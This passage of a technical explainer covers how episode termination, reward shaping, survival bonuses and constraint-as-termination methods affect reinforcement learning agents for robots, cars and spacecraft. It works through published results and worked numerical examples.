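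For the hovering arm, let Φ be 0.5 near the target and 0 everywhere else, including when the episode ends. Staying near the target now gives 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 per step, or −0.5 in total. Touching the target gives the bonus of 10 minus 0.5, which is 9.5. Success is better by exactly 10, the same as with no dense reward.

The cancellation is general. Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T, the discounted shaping rewards are

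[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. γΦ(s₁) cancels against −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) against −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions affect γᵀΦ(s_T), because they determine where and when the episode ends, but not Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. Setting Φ to zero at every terminal state removes the first term, so shaping shifts the return of every episode from s₀ by the same amount.

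Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives this derivation and an example of what goes wrong without the zero. From a state with zero potential, the agent can move to either of two terminal states:

| | Reward | Potential | Shaped reward | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending A | 0 | 1000 | 1000γ | 990 |
| Ending B | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ | 109.9 |

The agent should choose B, which gives a reward of 100. But with these potentials, it chooses A whenever 1000γ exceeds 100 + 10γ, or when γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1). Almost every training setup uses a higher discount factor. With both potentials at zero, the shaped rewards are 0 and 100 again.

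The same mistake can mislead several agents at once. In an example from Grześ, two agents' joint choices lead to a reward of 10, 9 or −10. A large potential on the worst outcome makes it a new equilibrium, so both agents head for −10 and neither gains by switching alone.

An easy coding mistake is to leave out the shaping reward on the last step, which isn't the same as setting the terminal potential to zero. Grześ once proposed leaving it out, and the 2017 paper explains why that fails. If the state just before the end has a potential of 1000, the agent has already collected shaping rewards for getting there. With a terminal potential of zero, the shaping reward on the last step is 0 − 1000, which cancels them. Without shaping on the last step, the agent keeps them, and it will prefer endings it can approach through high-potential states.

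The correct rule can produce rewards that look like mistakes. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, and suppose a robot falls 3 metres from the goal, which ends the episode. The last shaping reward is 0 − (−3) = +3, which seems to reward the fall. But it only cancels the negative potential, and the total shaping reward for the episode is −Φ(s₀), the same as for a successful run from the same start. This potential is already zero at the goal, so the agent doesn't get a large deduction on the step that succeeds.

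Grześ extends the rule to any state where a run stops, including one reached at a fixed step limit. This is correct for an algorithm that counts no rewards after the stop. An algorithm that bootstraps at a time limit should keep the ordinary potential there, because the critic's estimate already includes future shaping rewards.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which proved the original theorem, also proves the converse, that any added reward without this form can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known shaping failures to such rewards. In one case from that period, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the same shaping reward repeatedly.

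### Training with only a step penalty

Dense rewards are popular because many designers expect a bare step penalty to give too little information to learn from. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Reacher, a simulated task in which a two-joint arm has to move its fingertip to a random target. The easy and hard versions differ in the size of the target. They compared three designs:

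- a guiding reward of minus the distance to the target, or 1 inside it, in episodes of 1000 steps;
- a contact reward of 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere, also for 1000 steps;
- a minimum-time design with −1 per step, which ends when the fingertip is in the target and almost still.

They trained 30 agents per design with the same algorithm and settings, then ran each finished policy for 500 episodes of 5000 steps. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward. Learning was slowest and varied most between runs with the minimum-time design. But the finished minimum-time policies reached the target about three times faster on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed on the target longer, earning over 500 more reward there. They scored as well on the guiding reward as the agents trained on it in the easy version, and better in the hard one. Agents from the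 other two designs did badly at the minimum-time task because they struggled to bring the fingertip to a near stop.

The step penalty may not have caused the difference, because the designs also end their episodes differently. In a 1000-step episode, an agent that arrives early collects most of its training data while sitting on the target. The minimum-time agent starts a new problem after every success, so it practises the approach more often. Testing a dense reward or a goal reward in episodes that also end at the goal would have separated the two causes.

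They handle time limits in an unusual way. If the arm runs out of time, the environment moves it to a new starting position but keeps the same target, and the episode continues. The agent also receives a penalty for the time the reset takes. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then arrives in 25 steps has a return of −385. The agent therefore never avoids penalties by running out of time. The reset penalty matters because a reset could place the arm closer to the target, and without the penalty, waiting for a reset might be better than moving.

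The time limit still affects learning because it changes how often an untrained agent reaches the goal by chance. A short limit may not leave enough time to reach it, and a long one can leave the arm stuck somewhere uninformative. Vasan and colleagues counted how many times a random policy hit the target in 20,000 steps under different limits, and agents learned better under the limits that gave more hits. They recommend treating the limit as a freely tunable setting of the learning system rather than as part of the task.

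A time limit can be checked quickly before training by counting how often the goal is reached in a fixed number of steps. Based on the simulations, the target was about 10 hits in 20,000 steps. At that rate, with the settings used, about one in eight training batches contains a success. On a physical Franka arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 hits each, and a limit of 30 seconds gave about 8. Collecting the 20,000 steps took 13 to 33 minutes, depending on the robot.

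Four robots (two arms and two wheeled machines) then learned from camera images with only the step penalty, in five runs each. The reported robot experience ranged from about one to four and a half hours, not including resets and charging. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than policies trained with a guiding reward, though they again stayed on target longer. The two- and threefold gains in simulation are therefore a poor guide to gains on physical robots. The need for chance hits also suggests that the systematic exploration Koenig and Simmons proved for tabular learning doesn't carry over fully to neural networks.

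### Reaching the goal or holding it

When an episode ends at success, nothing that happens afterward affects the agent's return. This is appropriate if another controller takes over at the goal or the job is finished, but not if the result has to last. For example, a robot arm that places a block on a shelf collects its full return as soon as the block touches the shelf, even if the block would have slid off two steps later.

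The ending condition in the Reacher experiment largely explains why the minimum-time policies held their position so well. The policies never received a reward for staying on the target, but the episode ended only when the fingertip was almost still, so they had to learn to brake. If the episode had ended at first contact, an arm sweeping through the target at full speed would have scored just as well as one that stopped there.

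In some tasks, the agent mostly has to hold the goal state after reaching it. Matignon and colleagues also trained an agent to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. Each trial always lasted 20 seconds, and after 10,000 trials the agent kept the pendulum up for about 14 of them. If the trial had ended the first time the pendulum came upright, the agent could have let it swing past that position without balancing it.

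A designer who wants both short episodes and a lasting result can make holding the result part of the ending condition, for example by ending the episode only after the block has stayed in place for 50 steps in a row. The agent then has to observe how many of those steps have passed, since the same position is worth more at step 49 than at step 1. A stricter condition also makes chance successes rarer, and a step penalty depends on those successes. Vasan and colleagues suggest starting with a loose condition and tightening it during training, and they demonstrated this once on each of their two arms.

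Either way, the designer should let test episodes continue past the goal and record whether the agent reached the goal at any point and whether it was still there at the end. A policy whose training episodes ended at success has not been trained on what comes after. If many more test episodes reach the goal than end there, the training condition counted successes that didn't last.

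## Ending the episode when the agent fails

Walker2d deducts nothing for a fall, but the fall ends the episode, so the robot loses the rewards it would have collected by walking on. This loss grows as the robot gets better at walking. At a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a competent walker loses about 100 in discounted reward by falling, and a beginner that would have stayed up for ten more steps loses about 9.6.

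An explicit penalty therefore matters less as the robot improves. A deduction of 10 roughly doubles the reward the beginner loses by falling, but increases the reward the expert loses by only a tenth.

The hidden penalty also decides how much risk a trained robot takes. A gait that pays r per step and falls with probability p on each step has a value of

r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Suppose a safe gait earns a reward of 1 per step and never falls, while a faster gait earns 1.1 per step but sometimes falls, which ends the episode. At γ = 0.99, the faster gait is better if it falls less than about once in 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.999, it has to fall less than about once in 10,000 steps. This change in the discount factor cuts the acceptable fall rate by about a factor of ten, even though the reward function is the same.

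### Learning to fall

The walker with a step penalty got a higher return by falling, and real reward functions can create the same incentive less obviously. Reward functions for walking robots often penalize effort and rough movement, and an untrained robot receives these penalties long before it gets any reward for walking.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated four-legged robots with a reward of this kind, made up of nine terms. Two reward the robot for following commanded speeds and add up to at most 1.5 before scaling by the length of a time step. Six are penalties, including ones for motor torque, abrupt changes in motor commands and vertical movement of the body. The last term encourages long steps and is negative when a foot spends less than half a second in the air.

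The penalties can easily outweigh the positive rewards. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 metre per second receives about 0.02 of the 1 available for forward speed. If its body moves up or down at 0.6 metres per second, it loses 1.44, nearly all it could earn by following its commands perfectly. The environment resets the robot when its body touches the ground, and none of the nine reward terms penalizes this. Crashing therefore gives a higher return than continuing whenever the expected total reward from the remaining steps is negative.

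A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, describes a possible example of this. The reward started very low and rose to around zero, while the average episode started long and shrank to almost nothing. The robot thrashed its legs and touched the ground right after each start. The post doesn't establish the cause, and a faulty robot model could also produce short episodes. But the episodes got shorter as the reward rose, which is the pattern to expect from an agent learning to escape a stream of penalties.

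The notes of a small driving project, *reward redesign*, explain why its agent learned to crash early. With the traffic simulator's safety rules switched off, the agent received about −0.5 on every step, or −2500 over a full episode of 5000 steps. A collision ended the episode with a penalty of only 1. According to the notes, crashing at step 100 improved the total reward by about 2400, and no fixed collision penalty can robustly fix the problem.

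That conclusion is too pessimistic for an agent that discounts. At γ = 0.99, losing 0.5 on every future step adds up to −50, not −2400, so a penalty above 50 would make crashing the worse choice for a car that can still avoid it. The notes are right that this threshold is fragile, since it becomes 500 at γ = 0.999 and changes whenever someone rescales the reward. Changing the step reward so that reasonable driving earns a positive reward is safer.

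### How large a survival bonus should be

A constant reward for staying upright is one way to do that. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) measured the effect of its size on a version of PyBullet's two-legged walker. They trained with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, ten runs each, using TD3, an algorithm that learns a critic from stored experience. They tested every policy without the bonus so the scores were comparable.

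A bonus of 1 did far better than a bonus of 0 or 5. The robots fell forward with no bonus, and with a bonus of 5 they balanced and never took a step.

The formula for risky gaits suggests why a large bonus backfires. Suppose walking adds 1.5 per step in forward reward, and a robot that is still learning to walk falls once in 100 steps on average. Reda and colleagues used γ = 0.99, which gives:

| Bonus per step | Value of standing still | Value of trying to walk |
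|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 | 126 |
| 5 | 500 | 327 |

With a bonus of 5, an unsteady robot loses so much reward by falling that it does better not trying to walk. Walking would have a value of 650 for a robot that never fell, but a robot can't get that good without falling for a while first. With no bonus, trying to walk has the higher value, so the table doesn't explain why the robot fails in that case. A robot that topples forward collects some forward reward right away, loses little by falling, and may never learn to walk.

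The standing trap can be worse when the policy chooses target joint angles instead of motor torques, because one constant set of angles is enough to hold the robot upright. Reda and colleagues found that policies trained this way learned to stand very easily. To get the two-legged walker out of the trap, the researchers began training with a wider range of starting postures and returned to the usual start after 180,000 steps.

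The paper's experiments on episode endings test time limits and keep the definition of a fall constant, so they don't show how strict that definition should be.

### Clipping the reward at zero

Some code for legged robots replaces any negative total reward with zero. By default, the open-source training framework LeggedGym-Ex turns on an option in *legged_robot_config.py* to use only positive rewards, and sets the weight of the explicit termination penalty to zero. The framework shares several settings with Rudin and colleagues' experiments, including 4096 parallel robots and 20-second episodes, though their paper doesn't mention clipping negative totals.

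When each step's total reward is clipped at zero, no future can be worth less than zero, so falling never raises the return. But an untrained robot whose totals are all negative then gets zero whatever it does. It loses nothing by falling, and it has no reason to thrash less, because totals of −0.5 and −5 both become zero. The penalties affect learning only once the robot gets enough reward from walking to bring its total above zero.

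Clipping negative rewards to zero also changes which movements score best. For example, a smooth gait might total 0.4 on every step while a jerky one alternates between +1 and −3. The jerky gait averages −1 per step without the clip, which is worse than the smooth gait, but 0.5 with it, which is better. A robot can therefore concentrate its worst movements in steps where the reward is already zero. Raising the penalty weights in response may make no difference, because the clip already sets the reward for those steps to zero.

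An explicit penalty for falling vanishes too if the code adds it before the clip, so it has to come after.

The clip can be easy to miss in training logs. If the code logs the separate reward terms before it clips the total, the logged terms can sum to −2 on a step where the agent received 0. A designer who uses them to work out whether the agent gains by falling would conclude that it does, when falling makes no difference to its return. The calculation has to use the reward that reaches the learning algorithm.

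### What the ending does to the training data

Ending the episode at a fall also changes what the agent trains on. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to imitate recorded human movements such as walking and backflips. Episodes lasted up to 20 seconds, or 600 steps at 30 actions per second. Early in training, if the episode continued after a fall, a character that fell after one second and couldn't get up would spend the other 570 steps on the floor.

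Without an early ending, 95% of that beginner's data would show a character struggling on the ground. Peng and colleagues argue that the networks would use much of their capacity on these hopeless states, much as a classifier does badly when nearly all its training examples belong to one class. Their environment therefore ended the episode when the torso or head touched the ground, and the character earned no reward for the remaining time.

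They compared training with and without this rule on four movements. In both cases, each training episode began at a random point in the recorded movement, so the character could experience the middle of a flip before it had learned to jump. For the test, they switched off the early ending and always started from the same pose. Scores range from 0, the lowest possible return, to 1, the highest.

| Movement | Episode ends at a fall | Episode always lasts 20 seconds |
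|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

Ending the episode on failure more than doubled the score on the three acrobatic movements and made almost no difference to walking. Most of the figures come from a single training run, though Peng and colleagues report consistent behaviour across repeated runs. The gaps on the acrobatic movements are probably too wide to be due to chance.

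The comparison doesn't separate the penalty from the effect on the data. When falls didn't end the episode, some characters fell over and mimed the movement lying down. This works because matching the recorded joint angles and joint speeds makes up 75% of the imitation reward, and a character can match many of them on the floor. Ending the episode removes both that reward and the floor data. One could test the penalty alone by keeping the simulation running after a fall with zero reward, and the data effect alone by stopping at the fall but bootstrapping, as an algorithm does at a truncation.

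Some failures are also hard to see in the scores. When Peng and colleagues kept the early ending but started every training episode from the same pose, the backflip scored 0.730, not far below the full method. But the character only made a small backward hop and stayed upright, never completing a flip.

### What the agent never learns

A robot whose episode ends at every fall gets no practice at standing up again. That is a serious problem for a robot that will work where nobody can lift it. Peng and colleagues trained separate policies for getting up, one from lying face down (about 49 million samples) and one from lying face up (about 66 million). Getting up needs its own ending rule, because the skill would be impossible to train if the episode ended when the torso touched the ground.

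They then combined the two getting-up policies with six acrobatic ones. At the start of each movement, the system compares the critics' estimates for the character's current state and tends to pick the policy with the highest estimate. When the character falls, one of the getting-up policies takes over without a hand-written rule to detect the fall.

The designer's choice of which mistakes end the episode also determines how much the agent learns about recovering from them. In Rudin and colleagues' experiments, the robot receives a small penalty if a knee or shin hits the ground, but the episode ends only if its body does. The environment also pushes each robot every 10 seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 metre per second in each direction, so the robot gets plenty of practice at catching itself. LeggedGym-Ex can also delay the reset after a failure. The default delay is 0.1 seconds, which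 gives the robot five more actions at its usual rate of 50 per second.

An early ending also leaves whatever happens afterwards out of the return. Suppose a robot can no longer avoid falling but can still choose between landing on its padded side and landing on a person's foot. If the episode ends on contact, the return after contact is zero either way, so the agent is indifferent between the two unless the last step's reward differs. The designer has to include any later harm in that reward.

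*ReBound*, a paper on cars learning to drive fast, makes the collision penalty proportional to the speed just before the crash. Under its settings, the penalty is 3 for a crash at 3 metres per second and 8 for a crash at 8 metres per second. An agent that can't avoid the wall therefore still gains by braking.

### When driving resumes after the crash

The cars in *ReBound* are one-tenth scale and usually survive a crash. The researchers wanted them to learn on a real track without anyone carrying them back to the start. A learned policy drives, and after a collision a fixed controller backs the car away from the wall and returns control to the policy. Although driving then resumes, the standard learning target still counts no reward after the collision.

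A car that drives steadily at 3 metres per second earns 0.3 per step, for a discounted return of 30 at γ = 0.99. A collision carries an explicit penalty of 3. If the collision counts as a termination, the car also loses the 30. But if recovery takes 38 steps, the average on one of the simulated tracks, the car resumes earning the same rewards after that delay, which reduces the return by about 9.5. Recovery in 10 steps would reduce it by only about 3, while termination would still remove all 30. The faster the recovery controller, the more the standard target overstates the loss from a crash.

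The paper calls the excess a hidden collision penalty. Its replacement target is

r + γᴸ × (value of the best action after recovery)

where L is 1 plus the number of steps the recovery took. The fixed controller earns no reward while it works, so a crash costs the explicit penalty and the lost time. Because no episode ever ends, the values get large, and the researchers also subtract a running estimate of the average reward from every step. A constant like this would distort a task with endings of different lengths, but here it shifts every value equally.

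They compared three ways of counting a collision, keeping the rest of the learning system the same. One ended the episode, one bootstrapped as if recovery were instantaneous, and one used the new target, which subtracts the average reward. They trained each version five times on each of three simulated tracks, then tested it from ten starting points for up to 500 steps. Each test run stopped at the first collision, so driving after a recovery earned no credit. The table gives the average return and, in brackets, the share of test runs that ended in a collision.

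| Track | Collision ends the episode | Instant recovery | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabTrack-Sim | 52.9 (70%) | 11.1 (100%) | 139.7 (3%) |
| MoscowRaceway | 136.3 (87%) | 84.5 (100%) | 234.8 (30%) |
| Oschersleben | 161.9 (73%) | 52.7 (100%) | 220.7 (33%) |

The new target penalizes a crash less than termination does, yet cars trained with it crashed less often. The researchers' explanation is that its values are easier for the critic to learn. Under termination, the true value falls to almost zero just before a collision. The critic smoothed over this drop, so it was least accurate where a fast car most needs accuracy. Under the new target, the value falls by only about a third, and the critic's estimates followed it more closely.

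Penalizing crashes too lightly was even worse. With instant recovery, the agent received only the explicit penalty for a crash, and every test run ended in a crash. The driving project whose agent learned to crash early also tried reporting collisions as truncations so that the algorithm would bootstrap. This stops the agent from escaping negative rewards by crashing, but it can leave the agent with little reason to avoid the wall.

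Without subtracting the average reward, the corrected target scored below standard termination on all three tracks. With SAC, a different learning algorithm, the full method improved the return on two tracks but reduced it on the third, from 256.5 to 186.8. The critic also discounted the value after slow recoveries too little. When the researchers changed the recorded recovery time to 640 steps, a small critic trained without the subtraction kept 31% of the value after the crash, when it should have kept less than 1%.

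In tests on the real car that stopped at the first collision, the new target averaged a return of 73, compared with 2 for termination. The researchers trained each method only once on the car, and the scores varied widely between starting points. The method also assumes that every crash is recoverable. If a crash wrecks the car, the agent can earn no further reward, so treating the crash as termination is correct.

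### Games with several lives

In video games that give the player several lives, losing a life is a failure that doesn't end the game, so a designer can mark either every lost life or only the end of the game as a termination.

If the episode ends only when the game is over, an agent may earn more by losing lives on purpose. Suppose a game has three lives, and losing one sends the player back to the start of the current level. On each life, the agent can collect 10 points on the first level, but on the second it collects only 1 before dying. Ignoring discounting, an agent that finishes the first level and moves on collects 10 + 3 × 1 = 13 points. An agent that dies on purpose at the end of the first level each time collects 3 × 10 = 30.

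Marking each lost life as a termination removes this exploit. Dying at the end of the first level is then worth 10 and moving on is worth 11. But the agent now treats its first life as its last. Suppose a shortcut earns 20 points but loses a life, and the agent could earn 50 points by playing on without it. The agent skips the shortcut, even if it could earn the same 50 points with its next life. The termination is also false, and the agent could detect this because the game continues with one life fewer. Reported scores should therefore cover whole games, whatever counted as an ending in training.

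## Turning rule violations into a chance of ending

A robot either falls or stays up, but it can exceed many limits slightly and keep going. Solo-12, a light four-legged research robot, should not apply more than 3 newton-metres (Nm) of torque at a joint, because more could damage its motors. A designer could subtract a penalty for excess torque from the reward. The penalty would need a weight large enough to discourage excess torque but small enough that the robot still walks. The penalty for each of the other limits would need its own weight too.

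Ending the episode at any violation removes the need for penalty weights. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) proposes this because an ideal policy never breaks a limit, so it doesn't need to learn what happens afterward. But an untrained robot with dozens of limits breaks at least one on almost every step. Its future reward is then zero whether the violation is small or large, so it can't learn to tell them apart.

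*CaT* (Constraints as Terminations; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) ends the episode with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. The episode ends only in the learning target while the simulator keeps running, so the robot can still learn to get back within its limits.

### From a violation to a price

For each limit i, let cᵢ be the amount by which the robot exceeds it, or zero if the robot is within it. Let mᵢ be a running average of the largest excess in recent batches of training data, and pᵢ the highest ending probability the designer allows for that limit. The probability of ending at this step is

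δ = the largest, over all limits, of pᵢ × min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1)

Suppose a joint applies 3.6 Nm, which is 0.6 Nm over the limit. If the largest recent excess is 1.2 Nm and pᵢ is 0.2, then δ = 0.2 × (0.6 / 1.2) = 0.1.

The algorithm doesn't draw a random number to decide whether the episode ends. It uses the average outcome, so the learning target becomes

(1 − δ)(r + γV(s′))

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and V(s′) = 100, a violation lowers the target from 100 to about 90. If V(s′) were 10, the violation would lower the target by only about 1. The penalty therefore grows as the robot improves, like the hidden penalty for a fall.

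Repeated violations reduce the value much more. A robot that earns 1 per step and violates the limit at δ = 0.1 on one step in a hundred has a value of about 91, compared with about 8 if it does so on every step.

*SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026), a study of spacecraft docking, claims that no immediate reward can justify a violation under this method. That is true at δ = 1, where the target is zero whatever the reward. But at δ = 0.1, an extra reward of more than 11.1 on the violating step would make up for the lost future reward.

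*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that only one limit affects the return at each step, because the formula takes the largest term. If excess torque already gives δ = 0.2, also breaking a joint-speed limit that would give δ = 0.15 on its own doesn't lower the return any further.

### Tightening the limits during training

Chane-Sane and colleagues set pᵢ = 1 from the start for hitting the ground with the body or knees and for landing too hard on a foot. For the other limits, including torque, they raise pᵢ from 0.05 to 0.25 over training, so the robot can explore before it has to comply.

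The running average mᵢ also tightens the limits. Early in training, when the largest excess torque might be 6 Nm, an excess of 0.6 Nm gives δ = 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Late in training, if 0.6 Nm is the largest excess, it gives δ = 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, a chance of ending 50 times as large. The scaling applies to the strict group too, so a landing that is slightly too hard gives only a small chance of ending if other landings in the batch were much harder.

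The method needs three changes to PPO, a widely used algorithm that collects a batch of experience with the current policy, learns from it and discards it. The code computes δ for each step, multiplies the reward by 1 − δ, and replaces the usual termination flag with δ. That flag is normally 0 or 1, so the learning library has to accept fractions. One sentence in the CaT paper describes multiplying rewards by δ, which would reward the robot only for violations, but the paper's pseudocode correctly uses 1 − δ.

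### Why the future has to be worth something

If r + γV(s′) is −100, a 10% chance of ending raises the target to −90. The robot gains 10 by breaking its torque limit, and a larger violation gains it more. As with a fall, breaking the limit is rewarded wherever the expected return is negative, and non-negative rewards prevent this.

Chane-Sane and colleagues assume non-negative rewards and note that this loses no generality as long as rewards have a lower bound, since a designer can add a constant. The constant removes the reversal, but it also changes how strict the limits are. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, adding 1 makes the future return at most 100, so a violation with δ = 0.1 reduces the expected return by at most 10. Adding 10 instead puts the future return between 900 and 1000, so the same violation reduces it by at least 90. The robot's possible task gain from violating the limit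 stays the same, so a larger constant gives more weight to obeying it.

### Results on Solo-12

Chane-Sane and colleagues first trained simulated robots to follow speed commands on flat ground, using more than 60 constraint terms. The table gives averages over four training runs.

| Method | Total reward | Time with a joint over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends the episode | 0 | not applicable |
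| CaT with pᵢ = 1 for every limit | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O, a penalty-based method | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

Both strict versions failed to learn to walk, which supports the case for a graded probability. The comparison with N-P3O is weaker evidence. The researchers built that baseline themselves and had to turn two of its constraints into rewards because it struggled to converge.

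They then ran policies trained on rough terrain on the real robot, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. CaT succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version that treated the speed command as another constraint succeeded in 90.6% of attempts but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time. Most of the gain came from climbing stairs sideways, where the first version often did not walk.

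A third version applied the style limits everywhere, while the other two applied them only on flat ground. It succeeded in 34.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 3.7% of the time. One style limit keeps the body level, and a robot can't climb a platform as high as its own body without tilting. Adding limits that conflict with the task made the robot worse at staying within the other limits.

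### Constrained optimisation

A designer can also state the acceptable violation rate directly. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained legged robots with 11 constraints, such as keeping the average share of joints over their torque limit below 2.5%. A second critic predicts the discounted total of violations, J, for each constraint, and the algorithm adds a barrier term to the objective:

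log(d − J)/t

Here d is the allowed total and t is a setting. As violations increase, the barrier's penalty grows at a rate of 1/(t(d − J)). At t = 100, this rate is 0.01 when the policy's total is 1 below the limit and 1 when it is 0.01 below, so the constraint has almost no effect until the total is close to the limit.

The logarithm is undefined when a policy exceeds its allowance, as an untrained policy usually does. The algorithm therefore sets a temporary allowance slightly above the policy's current total and lowers it as the policy improves.

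Kim and colleagues used this method to train controllers for seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kg, changing only one reward weight between them. During about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, an average of 0.2% of one real robot's joints were over the torque limit. The 0.5% for Solo-12 is the share of time when at least one joint was over, so the two figures can't be compared directly. With 12 joints, an average of 0.2% could mean that some joint is over the limit up to 2.4% of the time.

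The barrier method's main advantage over CaT is its explicit allowance. In CaT, setting pᵢ to 0.25 doesn't correspond to any particular violation rate. The barrier method also works with negative rewards, because no constraint ends the episode. All three reward terms in this study are zero or negative, so using them unchanged with CaT would have rewarded violations. But the barrier method needs the extra critic and has its own settings. With t = 1000, unwanted body motion averaged 0.45, above the limit of 0.35.

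Both methods still use weights to balance parts of the task itself, such as speed and smoothness. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) criticizes earlier constraint methods, including CaT, for this and proposes building the whole task from constraints.

### Stochastic decision horizons

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the running average with a fixed formula. The probability of continuing is

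α = exp(−λ × (c₁ + c₂ + …))

and the learning target is α(r + γV(s′)). With λ = 0.2 and violations that add up to 0.5, α is 0.905, so the agent loses 9.5% of its future. Since the violations add up, breaking a second limit always costs something extra. The simulator again keeps running after a violation.

The formula suits off-policy algorithms, which store past experience and learn from it many times. The researchers store the raw rewards and violations and compute α only when they use a transition, so they can raise λ during training and apply the new value to old data. If they stored the computed probabilities instead, the critic would learn from probabilities based on both old and new values of λ.

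Off-policy algorithms often penalize the agent at each step for departing from a reference policy. After a notional ending, AS-SAC stops both these penalties and the rewards, while VT-MPO stops only the rewards. The choice matters because a constant penalty per step, which ordinary SAC can ignore, affects how long an AS-SAC agent prefers to survive.

The VT-MPO experiments used three simulated humanoids with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus muscular effort, and the limits covered walking speed, impact with the ground, joint torque and the number of active muscles. The 1 is essential because without it all future rewards would have been negative, and the agent would have gained by breaking the limits to end the episode.

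The comparison method, EWA, adjusts the weight on effort during training. The researchers scored how closely each gait matched human walking at each method's best checkpoint over three runs. Neither method optimises this score. VT-MPO scored 75.9%, 70.1% and 62.9% on the three models, and EWA 75.8%, 69.3% and 64.6%. VT-MPO trained more steadily and reached its best score on the largest model after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for EWA. The researchers caution against treating these step counts as a measure of convergence speed.

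### Where the weights go

On the 22-muscle humanoid, with a speed limit as the only constraint, changing λ between 0.05 and 1 mainly affected early training. Results varied more on Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks that allow a total violation cost of 25 per episode. The table gives AS-SAC's return, with cost in brackets, for a running robot with a speed limit and a car that must navigate among hazards.

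| λ | HalfCheetah | CarButton |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8797 (975) | 11.3 (232) |
| 0.05 | 2918 (2.2) | −0.1 (77) |
| 0.1 | 2868 (1.2) | 0.0 (0) |
| 0.5 | 2766 (0.3) | 0.1 (137) |

The running robot behaves similarly for any λ of 0.05 or more, but no value of λ gives the car both a useful return and an acceptable cost.

One reason for such failures is that the average survival probability doesn't show how large the total violations are. Suppose one episode in ten breaks the rules and the rest don't. At λ = 0.2, a total violation of 25 in the bad episode leaves a survival probability below 1%, and a total of 2500 leaves essentially zero. Average survival is about 90% in both cases, but the average total violation is 2.5 in the first and 250 in the second. A designer with a limit on total violations, such as fuel use or radiation exposure, needs a method that adds them up.

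The units used to measure each violation also act as a weight on that limit, even with a single λ. The researchers divide excess knee torque by the limit of 80 Nm, so 96 Nm counts as a violation of 0.2 and α is 0.96 at λ = 0.2. In raw newton-metres, the violation would be 16 and α would be 0.04. The choice of thresholds matters too. They searched extensively for the thresholds that gave the most human-like gait, and the lower-back torque limit ended up at 10, 40 or 80 Nm depending on the model and run. The thresholds at least have physical units, so a designer can check them against the body, which is harder to do with a reward weight.

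### When the price is wrong

CaT scales violations automatically by dividing them by mᵢ, but this can fail in tasks with several phases. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-armed spacecraft to approach a piece of tumbling debris, grip it and stop its rotation. If violations of a limit reach 100 during the approach, a violation of 2 during the grip gives δ = 0.005 at pᵢ = 0.25, so the limit has little effect during the grip, when precision matters most.

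They split each such limit into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only near contact, each with its own running average. In the example, the tight limit would give δ = 0.25. The trained policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1000 simulated trials, while the usual single limit failed in their comparison.

The chance of ending can also keep the agent away from its goal. Arora and colleagues trained a simulated small satellite to dock, with a speed limit of 0.05 metres per second in the last half-metre. Under CaT, the satellite entered the docking corridor in 3.7% of episodes and never finished docking. It hovered outside, where the reward was nearly as high and the limits hardly applied.

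At γ = 0.99, a constant 30% chance of ending at the goal reduces the value of staying there to 2.3% of what it would otherwise be. Hovering away from the goal is then better unless the reward per step is over 40 times as large at the goal. A satellite that enters slowly and keeps to its other limits doesn't face this risk of ending, so hovering is best seen as a behavior an agent can get stuck in before it learns to brake.

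Their remedy adds a second critic that predicts a reward of 1 for every step in the docked position, and violations don't reduce this reward. The satellite then completed 79.4% of its dockings. Its compliance with the limits fell from 97.1% to 94.5%, entirely because it broke the line-of-sight limit more often.

All these methods influence what the policy learns, but they don't check its actions after training. A trained Solo-12 runs an ordinary network, and nothing stops that network from requesting a torque of 4 Nm. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* states that its method discourages unsafe actions without prohibiting them. For limits that must never be exceeded, the paper recommends adding a mechanism such as a shield, which replaces unsafe actions before the robot carries them out, or using such a mechanism instead.

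## Deadlines that belong to the task

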